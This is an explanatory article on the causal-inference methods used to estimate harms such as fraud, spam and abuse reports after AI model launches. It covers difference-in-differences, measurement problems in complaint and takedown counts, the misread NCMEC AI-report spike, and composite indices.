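# Estimating the societal effects of AI releases from indirect indicators and launch dates

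## The question and the basic comparison

When a company releases a new AI model, nobody records how much fraud, spam, abuse or lost work follows from it. The victim of a phishing email, a message that tricks people into handing over passwords or money, usually can't tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote it, and neither can the agency that takes the complaint. Researchers therefore estimate these effects from indicators, which are counts that provide indirect evidence and that others collect for another purpose. Examples are the number of complaints to a consumer agency and the number of fake websites that security firms find. Researchers look for a change in these counts after the launch date, the day the model or tool first became available to the public.

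The best-known launch is that of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Eleven months later SlashNext (2023), a company that sells email security, announced that malicious phishing emails had risen by 1,265% since the last quarter of 2022. Its chief executive said the timing was "not a coincidence". The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association that counts phishing websites instead of messages, recorded a decline during 2023. Its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 3rd Quarter 2023* (2023) lists a record 1,624,144 attacks in the first quarter and 999,956 in the third, about the level of late 2021. The count for the third quarter of 2025 in APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Reports* is lower still, at 892,494.

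The fall in phishing websites is weak evidence that ChatGPT was harmless, just as the rise in phishing emails is weak evidence that it did damage. Freenom, a firm that gave away web addresses, stopped doing so in January 2023. In earlier years, phishers had used its addresses for 14% of all attacks worldwide. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2023* (2024) attributes part of the fall to that shutdown. The totals don't show whether phishing would have fallen further without ChatGPT. Both claims lack a counterfactual, which is the value the indicator would have had without the release. Nobody can observe that value, so researchers have to estimate it by making an assumption, and their designs differ mainly in which assumption they make.

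Assuming that a complaint count would have stayed the same without the launch is the crudest approach, because these counts change all the time for unrelated reasons. In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) received more than a million reports of impostor scams, in which a criminal poses as a bank, an official or a relative. Reports of criminals posing as the government rose by 40%, which the FTC (2026) attributes partly to fake messages about unpaid road tolls, without mentioning AI. An analyst who compared the months before and after a 2025 model launch could easily have mistaken the effect of the toll messages for an effect of the model.

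A better estimate of the counterfactual comes from an outcome that is subject to the same outside forces but that the new tool affects little. Exposure is how strongly a given AI capability could affect a group, place or category. A program that writes fluent, personal messages is very useful to a scammer posing as a bank manager, but presumably less useful to one who takes payment for goods and never ships them. Complaints about undelivered goods, being less exposed, could then serve as a comparison group, meaning units that the release affects little and whose changes are used to estimate what would have happened without it.

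### Four quantities that go by one name

"The effect of AI on scams" can mean at least four things, and a sound estimate of one may be badly wrong for another.

The *effect of availability* is the difference between a world with the tool on the market and one without it, averaged over the whole exposed group, including people who never open the tool. Researchers can in principle estimate this effect from a launch date, because availability is what changes on that day.

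The *effect of using the tool* concerns only those who take it up, and it can be much larger than the average effect across the whole group. Suppose a launch raises the average scam gang's output by 5%, one gang in ten adopts the tool, and all the gangs were the same size to begin with. If the other gangs' output stays the same, the adopters' output must have risen by 50%. Estimating this second figure requires not only a launch date but also a measure of uptake (how many people in the group used the tool, and when) and the assumption that the launch did not affect non-users. That assumption would fail if, for example, adopters took victims away from non-users. Low uptake also makes early estimates small. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) point out in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* that a study of the first six months covers only early adoption, whereas within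 two years nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI.

Another quantity to estimate is the *effect of one model over its predecessor*. When a developer replaces a model with a stronger one, the comparison is with a world that still has the old model and whatever competitors sell. Researchers can in principle estimate the increment from the new model's launch date, provided that other releases do not cluster around it. An increment near zero would not show that AI is harmless in that domain, because the older model may already have done everything the criminals needed.

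The last quantity, the *share of a long trend that is due to AI as a whole*, cannot be estimated from a launch date. That share builds up over years, through many releases and as people learn what the tools are good for, and it has no start date. Adding up the estimates from successive launches doesn't give this share either, because the sum leaves out growth in use between launches.

These are easy to confuse. In *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, Luu and Samuel (2025) estimated that weekly reports of malicious internet addresses on the site AbuseIPDB jumped by about 1.12 million after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022, in a series that began the year at roughly 3.9 million. On a second site, Chainabuse, reports of cryptocurrency scams jumped by about 722 a week. They had no comparison group, so each estimate includes the effects of anything else that changed around that date.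 Even if ChatGPT caused the entire jump, the estimate would be the effect of one product becoming available. Luu and Samuel present it as evidence about the public release of generative AI models in general, and they explain it by what criminals do with such models, although neither dataset records whether any offender used one.

### Difference-in-differences with four numbers

In a hypothetical example of the simplest comparison, an agency has the average number of reports per week for a period before a tool launches and a period after.

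| Reports per week | Before | After | Change | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impostor scams (exposed) | 1,000 | 1,300 | +300 | +30% |
| Undelivered goods (comparison) | 500 | 600 | +100 | +20% |

Difference-in-differences is the change in the exposed group minus the change in the comparison group over the same period:

(1,300 − 1,000) − (600 − 500) = 200 reports a week.

The method starts with the 1,000 impostor reports from before the launch, adds the 100 by which the comparison category grew, and uses the total of 1,100 as the counterfactual. The agency observed 1,300 reports, so the method attributes the other 200 to the launch.

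The same four numbers yield other answers under other assumptions, and Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, set out the alternatives. One could assume that nothing except the launch changed over the period. The counterfactual is then the old level of 1,000 and the effect is 300. Or one could assume that the two categories would have stood at the same level after the launch, as if a coin toss had decided which of them the tool would help. The counterfactual is then 600, and the effect an absurd 700. Difference-in-differences lets the groups differ in size and lets both of them change over time. In exchange it requires parallel trends: without the release, both groups would have changed equally. If Y(0) stands for the number of reports in a world without the release, the condition is

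average change in Y(0), exposed group = average change in Y(0), comparison group.

Nobody can check this equation after the launch, because its left-hand side depends on the reports that would have been made without the launch, which nobody can observe. A researcher can show that the two categories moved together in earlier years, which helps, but they could still have diverged in the month of the launch for an unrelated reason. Baker and colleagues contrast this with a randomised trial, where random assignment makes the groups comparable. In a difference-in-differences study, the researcher has to argue that the trends would have been parallel.

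### Levels or ratios

"Changed equally" is also ambiguous. Equal could mean the same number of extra reports, which gave the 200 above. It could just as well mean the same percentage growth. The comparison category grew by a fifth, so on that reading impostor reports would have grown by a fifth as well, to 1,200, and the launch accounts for only 100 reports a week. As a ratio of growth factors,

1.30 / 1.20 = 1.083,

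an effect of 8.3%. Researchers usually get there by way of logarithms, where the difference between the two log changes is 0.262 − 0.182 = 0.080, and converting 0.080 back into a percentage returns the 8.3%.

So the choice of scale can halve the estimate, even when the arithmetic is correct. With slightly different data, it can even change the sign of the estimate. If the comparison category had risen from 500 to 700, the calculation in levels would give a counterfactual of 1,200 and an estimate of 100 extra reports. The calculation in ratios would give a counterfactual of 1,400, which would imply that the launch prevented 100 reports.

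Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, show that parallel trends survives every order-preserving change of scale if and only if, for any value, the share of units whose no-release outcomes are at or below that value changes by the same amount in both groups. This happens essentially only when the population splits into a part for which exposure is as good as random and a part whose outcomes would not have changed over time. Fraud categories do not look much like either part, so it is not safe to assume that parallel trends holds on both scales at once.

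Roth and Sant'Anna also offer a way to check whether parallel trends could hold on every scale. The check adds the comparison group's change to the exposed group's earlier distribution and tests whether the result is a possible distribution. In their illustration with US minimum-wage data for 2007 to 2015, the implied share of people earning between about $5 and $7 an hour was negative, so parallel trends could not hold on every scale. They found no such contradiction for 2010 to 2015, though passing the check does not establish that the choice of scale is harmless. The check requires a distribution for each group, for instance across many regions or online communities, so it cannot be run on two national totals.

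The right scale depends on how the counts arise. If a simpler complaint form persuades 20% more victims of every kind of fraud to report, the categories grow in proportion and should be compared as ratios. If a new partner organisation starts forwarding 100 complaints a week in each category, they grow by the same amount and should be compared in levels. Proportional growth is often more plausible when the categories differ greatly in size. But it is still an assumption about how reporting works, and a researcher who picks a scale makes such an assumption whether or not the paper mentions it.

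### Reading a published estimate

Real studies use more than four numbers. Ibrahim and Zaki wanted to know whether people had stopped asking one another for help online once ChatGPT could answer them. They compared monthly posts in 26 advice communities on the discussion site Reddit (legal advice, technical support and the like) with posts in 90 hobby communities such as knitting and houseplants. The "before" period ran from December 2021 to May 2022 and the "after" period covered the same calendar months a year later, so that seasonal swings would cancel. Their regression has the form

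log(1 + posts) = community term + month term + effect × (exposed and after launch) + error.

The community and month terms are fixed effects. A community fixed effect is a separate constant for each community, which absorbs whatever is permanently different about it, such as its size. A month fixed effect is a separate constant for each month, which absorbs anything that moved all the communities alike. Baker and colleagues show that with two groups and two periods, a regression of this kind gives exactly the same number as the subtraction. By using the logarithm, Ibrahim and Zaki chose to compare ratios.

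Posts in the advice communities rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 3.4% to a rise of about 14%. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repetitions of the study, if the study's assumptions hold. This one includes zero, so the data are compatible with no effect, but it excludes the 25% fall that other researchers had reported for Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The interval's width reflects chance variation between communities. If the parallel trends assumption fails, the whole interval is in the wrong place, however narrow it is.

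A placebo date is a date on which nothing was released, so running the study there shows what the method reports when the true effect is zero. Ibrahim and Zaki did this at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. For the advice communities, the placebo estimates averaged close to zero. For a smaller set of communities, where people ask questions out of idle curiosity, they averaged a fall in posts of about 18% relative to the hobby groups, because these communities had been shrinking at that pace for years. The estimate at the real launch was almost the same, a fall of 18.3%. Its p-value was 0.002, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap, and without the placebo dates it would have looked like strong evidence that a chatbot had replaced these communities.

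Spillover is an effect of the release on units that the study treats as unaffected. In the invented example, suppose the tool also helped fraudsters write convincing pages for fake shops, producing 40 of the 100 extra complaints about undelivered goods. Without the release, the comparison category would have grown by only 60, so the true effect on impostor scams, in levels, is 240 reports and the estimate of 200 is too low. If the launch instead led fraudsters to give up fake shops and impersonate banks, the comparison count would fall and the estimate would overstate the effect on impostor scams.

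Difference-in-differences is one of several designs for launch-date studies. Luu and Samuel used an interrupted time series, which projects one series' earlier trend forward without a comparison group. An event study estimates the outcome's path in each period before and after a date, often pooling several dates. Under staggered adoption, groups get the tool at different times, and the later groups can serve as a comparison for the earlier ones until they get it too. A synthetic control is a weighted average of unaffected series, chosen to match the affected series before the release. Bans and outages allow researchers to study the reverse change, because they take a tool away from people who already had it.

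## What fraud reports, spam counts, takedowns and help-desk tickets measure

A launch-date study finds changes in an indicator, and an indicator can change while the harm behind it stays the same. Before a scam, an abusive image or a software fault adds one to a count, it has to happen, someone has to notice it, somebody has to report it, and the organisation that keeps the count has to file the report under the label in question. For every count of this kind,

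recorded cases = incidents × chance of being noticed × chance of being reported × chance of being recorded under that label.

Each chance applies only to cases that passed the previous step, so the equation holds by definition. Duplicates and false alarms are added separately because they raise the count without a new incident.

Because the factors multiply, modest changes compound. Suppose that in the year after a launch incidents rise by 5%, the chance of notice by 10%, the chance of a report by 15% and the chance of the right label by 20%. The count then grows by a factor of

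1.05 × 1.10 × 1.15 × 1.20 = 1.594,

a rise of 59%. An analyst who took that for the growth in fraud would overstate it almost twelvefold.

Low reporting rates make such errors likely. The FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) cites research in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, a private body that handles consumer disputes. If one more victim in a hundred complained, the count would rise by 21% with no change in fraud.

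Comparing ratios cancels any factor that grows by the same percentage in both groups, but a factor that changes only in the exposed group stays in the estimate. An AI release can easily cause such a change. For instance, news stories about a voice-cloning tool might lead more victims of voice scams to recognise the scam and report it, while victims of undelivered parcels report at the same rate as before.

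### Fraud reports and the AI label

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) takes complaints from the public about online crime. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* counts 1,008,597 complaints and $20.9 billion in losses. It is the first IC3 annual report with a section on AI, which covers 22,364 complaints (2.2% of the total) and $893 million in losses (4.3%). The FBI did not label complaints as AI-related in 2023 or 2024, so the AI figures cannot be compared with earlier years.

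The label means that the complaint mentions artificial intelligence. It therefore misses victims who never suspected that a chatbot wrote the email they answered. It can also include cases in which the criminals used no AI. For example, someone who put money into a fake "AI trading" fund would presumably mention AI in the complaint, even if the swindlers wrote the sales pitch themselves.

The share of complaints that mention AI varies a great deal between types of crime:

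| Crime type, 2025 | All complaints | Mentioning AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% |
| Employment | 24,688 | 691 | 2.8% |
| Confidence/romance | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% |
| Phishing/spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% |

The share labelled as AI-related is lowest for phishing and for business email compromise, in which criminals trick a company into sending them a payment. Both rely heavily on written messages, where a language model seems most useful and its use is hardest for victims to see. Fake investment clubs, by contrast, use AI-generated videos of celebrities, which a victim may later recognise as fake. So the label probably reflects how visible AI is to victims more than how much criminals use it.

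The FBI compares the $632 million lost in AI-labelled investment scams with the more than $8 billion lost in all investment scams, and infers that many victims don't realise how much AI may be involved. That may well be true, but the gap would look the same if most investment scammers used no AI.

Scaling up the losses labelled as AI-related doesn't correct errors in the labelling. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* multiplies all losses reported to the FBI by 7.1 to allow for victims who never complain. The group's press release, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), puts AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, which is 7.1 times the FBI's figure of $893 million. At best the multiplier corrects for victims who don't report. It doesn't correct for victims who report without knowing that AI was involved, or for complaints that mention AI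 for some other reason.

Whole crime categories are usually a better outcome for a launch-date study than complaints labeled as AI-related, because a phishing complaint is counted whether or not the victim knows who or what wrote the message. However, any effect of AI is then mixed with everything else that changes the category's count, so the study needs a comparison group.

### Reported losses and the missing reports

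The FTC's Consumer Sentinel database, a second national count, recorded 3 million fraud reports and $15.9 billion in reported losses for 2025, up from 2.6 million reports and somewhat over $12 billion the year before. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026), a reprinted investigation by the Associated Press and Frontline, describes the growing losses as fuelled by advances in AI and cryptocurrency. The FTC's figures can't confirm AI's role. Novak (2026) notes in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting* that the agency's October 2026 report on older victims has no data on scams that use AI.

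How much fraud lies behind the reports is very uncertain. The FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025) works through an estimate for 2024. It starts from a study that matched customer records from nine FTC cases against the complaint database, to see which victims had reported. In cases with average losses under $1,000, 2.0% had. In cases with higher average losses, 6.7% had. Victims had reported $154 million in losses under $1,000 and $12.6 billion in larger ones, so the estimate is

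$154 million / 0.020 + $12.6 billion / 0.067 ≈ $196 billion.

But none of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, and losses of that size made up 93% of the reported total. If every victim who lost $10,000 or more reported it, only the smaller losses need scaling up, and the estimate drops to $31.3 billion. One assumption about a group for which the FTC has no direct evidence changes the estimate by a factor of six. The 2025 range for people aged 60 and over is wider still. They reported losing about $3 billion, and *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026) gives the FTC's range for their true losses as $13.3 billion to $119.5 billion.

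A launch-date study can estimate the percentage change in fraud without knowing what share of victims report it, but the estimate will be wrong if that share changes around the launch date. If the reporting rate is 5% both before and after the launch, a 10% rise in fraud produces a 10% rise in reports. The size of the harm in dollars stays unknown.

Results also depend on whether a study counts reports, counts victims who lost money or adds up dollars. In 2024 the number of fraud reports was stable, according to the FTC, while the share of people who said they had lost money rose from 27% to 38%. A count of all reports would have shown little change that year, while a count of reports with a loss would have shown an increase of about 40%. Dollar totals are the least stable of the three, because so few people account for most of the money. In the FTC's 2024 data, the 93% of losses mentioned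 above came from 13% of the people who lost anything, so a few hundred very large thefts could hide a real change in ordinary scams.

Counts from different agencies can also grow at very different rates in the same year. Fraud reports to the FTC grew by about 15% in 2025, while complaints about fraud and scams to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which handles complaints about banks and lenders, grew by 181%, according to *The Rise of Fraud Scams and Abuse Targeting Vulnerable Americans* (2026), a factsheet from an advocacy group. A single underlying rise in fraud is unlikely to explain both figures, so much of the change in at least one of them must come from who complains, where they complain, or how the agency sorts what it receives.

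### Spam counts

Counts of spam and phishing emails usually come from filters, so a message is counted only if a filter catches it. Suppose criminals send 1,000 malicious emails a day to a security firm's customers and the filter catches 90% of them. The firm counts 900, and 100 get through. The criminals then use a newly launched language model to send 1,200 a day, worded so well that the filter catches only 70%. The count falls to 840, while the number that get through rises to 360. Someone studying only the firm's count would conclude that the launch had reduced malicious email by about 7%. If the firm later improved its filter to catch 95%, the count would jump to 1,140, even though the criminals were sending the same emails as before.

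The count also depends on whose mail the firm sees. If the firm signs up a large bank, which attracts a lot of phishing, the total rises immediately. Dividing by the number of mailboxes corrects for growth in the customer base but not for a shift towards customers whom criminals target more often. A figure like SlashNext's 1,265% is hard to interpret without knowing whether the filter and the set of mailboxes stayed the same.

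Complaints from recipients measure the nuisance that gets past the filters. The FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026) reports that complaints about unwanted calls rose in the 2025 fiscal year but were still about 48% below their level in 2021, when the agency received some five million. Since 2021, callers may have dialled less often, phone companies may have blocked more calls before anyone's phone rang, or both. Complaints alone aren't enough to separate these explanations. An analyst who also has counts of blocked messages is in a better position. In the email example, blocked messages fall and complaints should rise, which points to messages slipping past the filter.

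### Takedowns measure enforcement as well as abuse

When a platform removes more posts, it may have faced more abuse or it may have looked harder:

takedowns = posts that break the rules × share that the platform finds and removes.

The second factor changes whenever the platform hires moderators, installs new detection software or rewrites its rules, and sometimes a new law changes it for the whole industry at once.

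In the United States, companies report child sexual exploitation on their services to the CyberTipline, a national clearinghouse run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). Like takedowns, these reports arise when a platform finds something that breaks a rule and acts on it. The REPORT Act of 2024 extended the duty to report, which already covered sexual abuse images, to online enticement and child sex trafficking. In 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, reports of enticement rose by 158%, to 1.4 million, and reports of trafficking rose by 323%. NCMEC attributes both increases in part to the Act, and says the new trafficking figures more realistically reflect a problem that already existed. A researcher studying a chatbot released in 2024 could have seen the jump in either series and attributed it to the chatbot.

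A change at one company can do the same, because five of the just over 300 companies that filed reports in 2025 accounted for more than three quarters of the 21.3 million total. Members of the public filed only about 170,000. These reports don't depend on the companies' legal duties or detection software, so they are a useful check on the main series, although publicity affects them too.

Totals also depend on whether a study counts reports, files or unique files. Companies sent NCMEC 29.4 million images in 2025, of which 48% were unique, and 26.3 million videos, of which 28% were unique. One old video that spreads widely can raise the file count without any new abuse or new technology, so a study of AI-generated material should count unique files where it can.

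A researcher with access to a platform's posts could avoid the enforcement factor by having reviewers judge a random sample from each month under one fixed rule. The share of violations in each sample would estimate how common abuse was that month.

### Help-desk tickets

A help desk opens a ticket when a customer or employee asks for help with a problem. An AI release can raise or lower the number of tickets without changing how well people are coping. Some users take their problem to a chatbot instead, so the desk never records it. Others open tickets about the new product itself, because they can't find a setting or don't understand what it has done to their files.

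Suppose a firm's staff have 1,000 problems a week and bring all of them to the help desk. The firm then introduces an AI tool that causes another 200 problems a week, and staff start solving 30% of all their problems by asking a chatbot instead of the help desk. The desk now receives 840 tickets a week, 16% fewer than before, although staff have 20% more problems.

The firm can separate these movements if it records the product each ticket concerns, keeps the chatbot's logs, and knows the date on which it placed a chatbot in front of the ticket form. After that date, tickets come from questions the chatbot did not settle, which are likely to be harder. An AI assistant for the support agents mainly affects how fast they resolve tickets and only indirectly how many arrive. Counts of public questions have the same ambiguity. When Ibrahim and Zaki found no clear fall in advice posts on Reddit,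 people who came to ask about ChatGPT could have offset those who left to use it.

### How 1.5 million AI-related reports misled the public

NCMEC began tracking CyberTipline reports connected with generative AI in January 2023. Its *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 such reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. For about six months in 2025 and early 2026, much of the press and some politicians took the last increase to mean that AI-generated abuse images had grown 22-fold in a single year.

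The misreading began in July 2025, when the *New York Times* published the count for the first half of that year under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. Companies had filed 485,000 AI-related reports, 380,000 of them from Amazon. Other outlets repeated the story, and a press release for a Senate bill cited it as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading at an alarming rate.

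Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, had doubts about the number because she had interviewed companies about how they filled in the form. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, she explains that one company might tick the "Generative AI" box for an image that a model had produced, another for a user who typed a request for such an image, and another for an old photograph that a user had uploaded to an AI tool. Companies could explain their choice in a free-text field, but did not have to.

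At the end of January 2026, Bloomberg reported that the 380,000 reports came from Amazon scanning its AI training data for known abuse images. Amazon compared hashes, short digital fingerprints that let a program recognise a copy of a file. Every report was a hash match, and by Amazon's account none concerned AI-generated material. So at least 78% of the AI-related reports in that half-year did not involve AI-generated images. Many of Amazon's reports may not have involved abuse images at all, because the company had deliberately set a loose threshold for a match, which it said produced a high percentage of false positives.

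The pictures already existed, so incidents need not have risen. Amazon started looking in a new place, reported what its software found, and ticked a box that put the reports under the AI label. These changes in the other three factors of the reporting identity, together with false alarms, were enough to produce the spike. Amazon AI Services filed 30,759 reports in all of 2024, about 84 a day. During the spike it filed more than 2,000 a day.

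NCMEC now publishes a breakdown. Of the 1.5 million reports for 2025, Amazon AI Services submitted 1.1 million, which contained no information that investigators could act on. The other categories are:

| AI-related reports in 2025, without Amazon AI Services | Number, at least |
|---|---|
| Users altering or engaging with an abuse file through AI, no text prompt included | 145,000 |
| Not enough information to know how AI was involved | 133,000 |
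| Users uploading a file with a prompt to try to generate abuse material | 30,000 |
| Abuse material that companies found in training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000 |

Pfefferkorn concluded from the Bloomberg story that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated abuse material. That seems a little too strong given the annual figures. Without Amazon AI Services, there are still between 330,000 reports (the sum of the listed categories) and roughly 400,000 (the rounded totals). The 67,000 reports of 2024 may include none, some or all of the 30,759 that the same Amazon unit filed that year. Growth without Amazon was therefore between fivefold and elevenfold. That is far less than 22-fold but still large, and these data don't show how much of it came from offenders and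 how much from companies ticking the box more often.

The number of files that NCMEC's own staff identify as AI-generated may be a steadier series, because one organisation applies the label. Its analysts had labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated by the end of 2025. The companies had flagged only about 11,000, although NCMEC had added an option to do so to the form in October 2023. The staff count still depends on how many files the analysts examine and how well they can spot synthetic images, which presumably gets harder as image models improve.

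After Pfefferkorn's letter, NCMEC told her that it was in the early stages of modernising its reporting system, partly to allow clearer and more detailed reports. It said the data would still be only as good as what companies chose to send. It has since noted that Amazon AI Services, Grindr and X.AI improved their reports in the first months of 2026. Better reports help investigators, but anyone who compares 2026 with 2025 will have to allow for another change in what the numbers mean.

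### When AI writes the complaints

An AI release can also change reporting directly, because people use AI to write complaints. Shin, Kim and Shin analysed 1,134,512 complaints to the CFPB from March 2015 to March 2024 in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models in US consumer financial complaints* (2026). They counted a complaint as likely AI-written only if a detection program gave it a score of at least 99%. The share of such complaints was close to zero until ChatGPT's launch and had reached 9.8% by March 2024.

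Companies also granted some form of relief, such as a refund or a correction, more often for likely-AI complaints (49.3%) than for likely-human ones (39.9%). Since people who use AI may differ from those who don't, Shin and colleagues used instrumental variables, which are factors that make AI use more likely but should not otherwise affect the outcome. They chose the share of households in a postal area with internet access and the share of residents who speak a language other than English at home. Before ChatGPT, neither share predicted whether a complaint would succeed. They estimated that using AI raises the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9).

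The estimate would be off if either factor began to affect relief differently after 2022, but experiments support the main finding. Shin and colleagues asked 1,010 people in three experiments to judge complaints as a company's complaint handler would. Participants were more willing to offer compensation when ChatGPT had edited the complaint, even though the facts were the same. The difference was about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale in two of the experiments and 0.17 in the other, which also kept the length equal.

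Successful complaints are an imperfect indicator of misconduct by banks because their number can rise without any change in how banks behave. If a tenth of complainants become 6.9 percentage points more likely to succeed, the overall success rate rises by about 0.7 points.

For a study of complaint numbers, it matters more whether AI leads people to complain who would otherwise have stayed silent. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't determine this from their data, but their 9.8% figure gives a rough range. AI added nothing to the count if all those complainants would have written anyway, and raised it by 10.9% (98 extra complaints for every 902 others) if none of them would have. The true maximum may be higher, because a threshold of 99% misses some AI-written text. If a study found a 10% rise in complaints in early 2024 and attributed it to AI-assisted fraud, the rise could instead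 have come from people using AI to complain.

The launch date does not help to separate scammers' use of ChatGPT from their victims' use, because both groups got access on the same day. Comparing regions does not easily solve the problem either. Early use of AI for complaints was concentrated in areas where more residents speak another language at home, so regions with high uptake would tend to show more AI-written complaints regardless of what local scammers were doing.

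### What to record about a series

Before using any of these series, a researcher should list, with dates, every change in how the counts were produced. It is best to make the list before looking at the months around the launch, so that a preferred result doesn't influence what goes on it.

Fraud counts can change when the set of contributors changes. The FTC's database combines reports from nearly 180 sources, and the agency added 70 data sources in 2025, in categories that include transportation and toll authorities. If toll authorities began passing on complaints that year, the 40% rise in reports of government impostors may be partly due to the new sources, along with the fake toll messages themselves. Recalculating the series using only contributors present throughout would show how much of the rise came from new sources. The FBI's IC3 also contributes to the FTC's database, so a rise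 in both the FBI and FTC series partly reflects the same complaints.

Counts also depend on how categories are defined and what happens to cases that fit none of them. The FBI assigns each complaint at most one crime type, and the types in its 2025 report add up to about 768,000, leaving out almost a quarter of all complaints. A change in how thoroughly analysts sort complaints could therefore change a category's count substantially. Phishing complaints from people aged 60 and over rose 17-fold, from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025. Over the same two years, APWG's third-quarter count of phishing websites fell by about a tenth. The two counts need not agree, because the FBI's category also covers calls and text messages, but a 17-fold rise in actual attempts is hard to believe. Anyone using the series would first need to explain the increase.

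Changes to the reporting form are worth recording separately because they can alter the counts. The FTC cites a study by the economists Grosz and Raval, which found that reports rose substantially after a redesign made the agency's reporting website easier to use. The increase was largest among older people, and a smaller share of people left out their age. Only about 46% of fraud reports in 2025 gave an age, according to Rijo, so an apparent rise in fraud against older people could come from more people filling in that optional field.

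For a new law or platform rule, the list should include both the date of enactment and the date each large contributor changed its practice. Companies take time to comply, and NCMEC published guidelines on the REPORT Act's requirements later than a researcher might assume.

Finally, agencies revise their figures. The FBI describes its statistics as an assessment at one point in time. Two tables in its 2025 report give different losses for victims aged 60 and over. Losses from tech-support fraud are $149,200 higher in one table, and losses from threats of violence are higher by the same amount in the other. Each category also has one more complaint in the table where its losses are higher. Apparently a single complaint changed category between the two tables, which moved the total for threats of violence from $244,840 to $394,040.

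Twice a year, the FTC deletes reports more than five years old from its database, unless a law-enforcement user has asked it to keep them. On that schedule, the individual reports from before ChatGPT's launch will be gone by the spring of 2028, and only researchers who saved a copy will be able to use them as a baseline.

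## Combining indicators into an index

Combining several indicators into one number, called a composite index, can cancel some of their errors. If four indicators measure the same harm, with errors that are equally large and independent, the typical error in their average is half the typical error in any one of them. An index also reduces the number of tests. A researcher who tests ten unrelated indicators at the usual 5% level has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm when the release had no effect. Correcting for multiple tests lowers that chance but makes real effects harder to find.

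Independence matters a great deal here. For k indicators whose errors have variance σ² and correlation ρ with one another,

variance of the average error = σ² × [1/k + (1 − 1/k) × ρ].

If the errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, averaging four indicators reduces the typical error by only 21%, and adding more indicators could not bring the total reduction above 29%. Fraud counts probably have correlated errors, since the FBI and FTC series share some complaints and one television report about scams can prompt complaints to both agencies. Worse, some errors begin at the launch. AI-written complaints can raise every complaint series together, and averaging removes none of that error.

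### Averaging standardised indicators

Kling, Liebman and Katz (2007), in *Experimental Analysis of Neighborhood Effects*, used the simplest kind of index. They studied an experiment that offered housing vouchers by lottery to families in poor US neighbourhoods. With 15 outcomes each for adults and young people, several subgroups and two kinds of voucher, they had 120 effects to estimate, so they first averaged related outcomes:

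z_j = s_j × (y_j − m_j) / d_j

index = (z_1 + z_2 + … + z_K) / K.

Here y_j is the value of outcome j, and m_j and d_j are its mean and standard deviation in the control group. The sign s_j is +1 or −1, chosen so that a higher score is better. In a launch-date study, the months before the launch can serve as the control group, and the signs can be chosen so that a higher score means more harm.

Averaging indicators makes effects easier to detect if they go in the same direction, but can hide them if they don't. In the group whose vouchers were valid only in low-poverty areas, adults' mental health improved by a statistically significant 0.079 standard deviations, but the 0.036 rise in the index of all 15 adult outcomes was not significant. Among young people the overall effect was close to zero (0.018), because young women gained 0.136 and young men lost 0.099.

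The same thing can happen with indicators of AI harm. Suppose that after a launch, measured in standard deviations, fraud reports rise by 1.0 and spam by 0.8, while takedowns fall by 1.2 and help-desk tickets by 0.6. The index is

(1.0 + 0.8 − 1.2 − 0.6) / 4 = 0,

although every series moved. One tool could even have caused all four changes, by writing scam messages, wording them so that moderation software misses them, and answering questions that customers used to send to the help desk.

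The researcher must also choose each indicator's sign, deciding whether a rise means more harm or less. Kling and colleagues knew that better mental health is good, but a fall in takedowns could mean less abuse or less enforcement. Counting fewer takedowns as more harm makes the index 0.6, and counting fewer tickets as harm too makes it 0.9. A researcher who picks the signs after seeing the data can always get a positive index. If the four changes were pure chance, each drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, picking the signs this way would produce an index of about 0.8 on average.

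### Weights taken from the data

An equal-weighted average counts the same information twice if two indicators are near copies. The economist Michael Anderson proposed a remedy in 2008, which is to weight by the inverse of the covariance matrix:

w = Σ⁻¹1 / (1′Σ⁻¹1).

Σ is the covariance matrix of the standardised indicators, and 1 is a column of ones. An indicator that moves closely with the others gets less weight than one that moves separately.

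Principal components analysis does nearly the opposite. The first principal component is the weighted sum a_1z_1 + … + a_Kz_K with the largest possible variance, given that the squared weights add up to one. It favours indicators that move together. A dynamic factor model also looks for shared movement, but adds a rule for how the shared part develops over time:

z_jt = λ_j f_t + e_jt, with f_t = φ f_(t−1) + u_t.

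The factor f_t is what the indicators have in common in month t, λ_j is how strongly indicator j follows that factor, and φ is how much of the factor carries over from the month before. The remaining terms are noise.

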